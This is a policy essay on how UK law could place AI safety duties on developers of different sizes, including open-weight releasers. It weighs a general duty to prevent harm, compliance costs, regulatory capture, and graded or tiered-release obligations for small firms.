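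The power could reach B through its customers. If an electricity company ran B's model on its own computers, ministers might order the company to stop, even though B would be hard to designate as a critical supplier. Lawyers could dispute whether B "provided" a free download, but an order to the electricity company would be much easier to enforce than a fine in Beijing. MPs considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

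Duties on uses do nothing about a criminal who runs the same model to attack the electricity company. They also need competent inspectors in every sector. Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that, eight days before the Commons debate, the Lords National Resilience Committee urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it. The resources matter at least as much as the wider scope, because each cyber regulator would need people who understand AI agents.

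### A general duty to prevent harm

The most ambitious remedy is a duty on everyone who develops AI to prevent harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee supported one in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It said the duty might be necessary along with four other approaches: targeted rules for known risks, digital rights with remedies, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety.

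The committee had found ten gaps in Britain's framework. One was that nobody had defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Four concerned what the authorities can find out. They have no legal right of access to models, and developers do not have to undergo independent checks, show evidence of safety before release or report incidents. Three concerned control over models still inside a company, releases that ought to be stopped and releases that nobody can reverse. The last two were weak routes to compensation and weak protection for whistleblowers.

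Most of these gaps concern what developers should have to do, but the committee's discussion of open-weight models bears more directly on whom a law should cover. The committee noted that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models, and that the models are cheap and easy to adopt but difficult to control after release. Models built abroad could therefore become part of the British economy without any British customer signing a contract with the developer. The committee's summary put the duty to prevent harm on "AI developers" without mentioning their size.

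The Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar conclusion two months earlier, starting from concerns about discrimination and privacy rather than catastrophic risk. It wanted whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for doing so. Its 20 recommendations included due diligence duties for both developers and the organisations that deploy their systems, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). These duties would involve looking for foreseeable harms and taking steps to reduce them.

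British workplace law suggests how a general duty could work. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Roughly, an employer has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. A chemical plant and a hairdresser have the same duty, but the chemical plant has to do far more to meet it.

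Suppose B's next release has a one-in-1,000 chance of enabling an attack that does £1 billion of damage. The expected damage is £1 million, so B could hardly refuse to spend £200,000 on a test that would remove most of the risk. E's chatbot might have a one-in-100 chance of costing a particular tenant £5,000, an expected loss of £50. Across 1,000 such tenants a year that comes to £50,000, which would justify having a housing lawyer check the standard answers but not hiring a team to test for biological weapons.

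Nobody knows whether B's chance is one in 1,000 or one in a million. Factory inspectors have long records of accidents with ladders and boilers, while AISI has only a few years of tests on models that companies keep replacing. A court would also have to decide whether B was responsible for an attack that a criminal carried out with C's modified copy. That decision would take years, and B might reasonably say that it could not have known the answer when it published the model.

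A vague duty may also deter the wrong developers. C, working anonymously, would ignore it, while a university laboratory with a cautious legal department might stop publishing safe models. Guidance could help by listing activities that normally need no further precautions, such as fine-tuning a model on legal documents. The committee warned that each of its five approaches had limits if the government relied on it alone.

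### What compliance costs

Good figures for the cost of a frontier AI law are scarce, because the laws are new and most covered companies are enormous. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI provide a rough comparison. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels research institute CEPS, estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. These estimates were for a company with no existing system, and the requirements differ from those for frontier models.

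€193,000 might be more than the three-person firm pays its whole staff in a year. The final AI Act therefore lets the smallest businesses follow simplified versions of parts of the quality system.

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a safety framework, testing and incident reporting require four people and cost $800,000 a year. That is 0.008% of A's $10 billion revenue, about 0.8% of the $105 million that Z.ai took in during 2025, and 40% of revenue for a firm that takes in $2 million. A could easily afford the expense, and might welcome it if it kept a few competitors out.

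Europe's data protection law offers some evidence of this effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the law took effect in 2018. A week after it did, the websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising, where regulators paid the closest attention. New rules can evidently help large firms without anyone intending it, but the effect may be temporary.

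### Regulatory capture, from both sides

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the risk "real and growing" in early 2024, according to the technology law society SCL. The committee feared that a small number of companies could quickly gain control of a critical market. AI regulation is especially vulnerable to capture, because the people who know enough to write the rules often work for those companies, or may hope to.

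The suspicion has grown since. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, pointed out that big American laboratories are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business. The warnings can still be true despite this conflict of interest. AISI, which sells no models, tested Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 and found serious hacking ability in both. Parliament would be wise to rely on tests like these and treat the companies' proposals with more caution.

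Open-weight developers also have a stake in how the rules are written. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) described a race between open and closed developers, with each side wanting rules that favoured it. Exempting every open-weight model would be as useful to Meta or Z.ai as banning such models would be to OpenAI. The report recommended making competition an explicit aim of AI policy and strengthening governance and transparency at DSIT and AISI. Publishing who advised on a threshold, and who paid them, would be a cheap first step.

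When the Lords debated that report in November 2024, one peer said ministers must not "limit open-source AI development or exclude innovative smaller players" (Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024)). Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argued that the American government should make safer open-weight models a national priority because China would otherwise dominate their development. Rules that drove out careful open developers would leave British firms choosing between expensive closed models and open ones from companies that Parliament can hardly influence.

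### Grading the duties

The best reply to these worries is that a law can give small firms some duties without imposing all of them. Employers with fewer than five staff have to assess health and safety risks but do not have to write the assessment down. The three-person firm could likewise be required to act on a serious danger it knew about, without having to complete any forms.

Peers suggested other ways to make the cyber rules cheaper for small firms. Clement-Jones wanted regulators to presume that a firm with a recognised security certificate had met the matching legal duty, unless they had reasonable grounds to think otherwise. The certificates included Cyber Essentials Plus, a government-backed scheme that many firms already use. AISI could help small AI developers in a similar way by publishing a standard test and accepting a pass as proof of compliance. The certificate would have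 to expire quickly, though, because a demanding test may become too easy within six months. Clement-Jones proposed reviewing the cyber standards every three years, which would be much too slow for frontier models.

Baroness Northover proposed a free national service to give small and medium-sized firms covered by the cyber rules advice and help with recovery after an attack. AISI could similarly offer small developers free testing. Testing B's model at public expense might look like a subsidy to a company worth $65 billion, so the offer should depend on what a developer can afford, not only on its revenue.

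Grading the duties also reduces the penalty for growing. If they all began with the fiftieth employee, hiring that person would cost the firm $800,000 a year on top of a salary, and some firms would stop at 49. A law that added notification first, then testing and finally outside audits as a firm grew would spread the cost. But it would be more complicated, and each extra step would give companies another threshold to dispute.

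The grading should also take into account how a developer releases its model. A piece in Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels whether or not they release the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, which avoids an all-or-nothing choice between open and closed. A developer might give the weights to vetted researchers first, then to everyone a few weeks later if the tests went well. For a small developer, this short delay could be much cheaper than a compliance department. It would also come before full release, when a warning from AISI could still change the decision.
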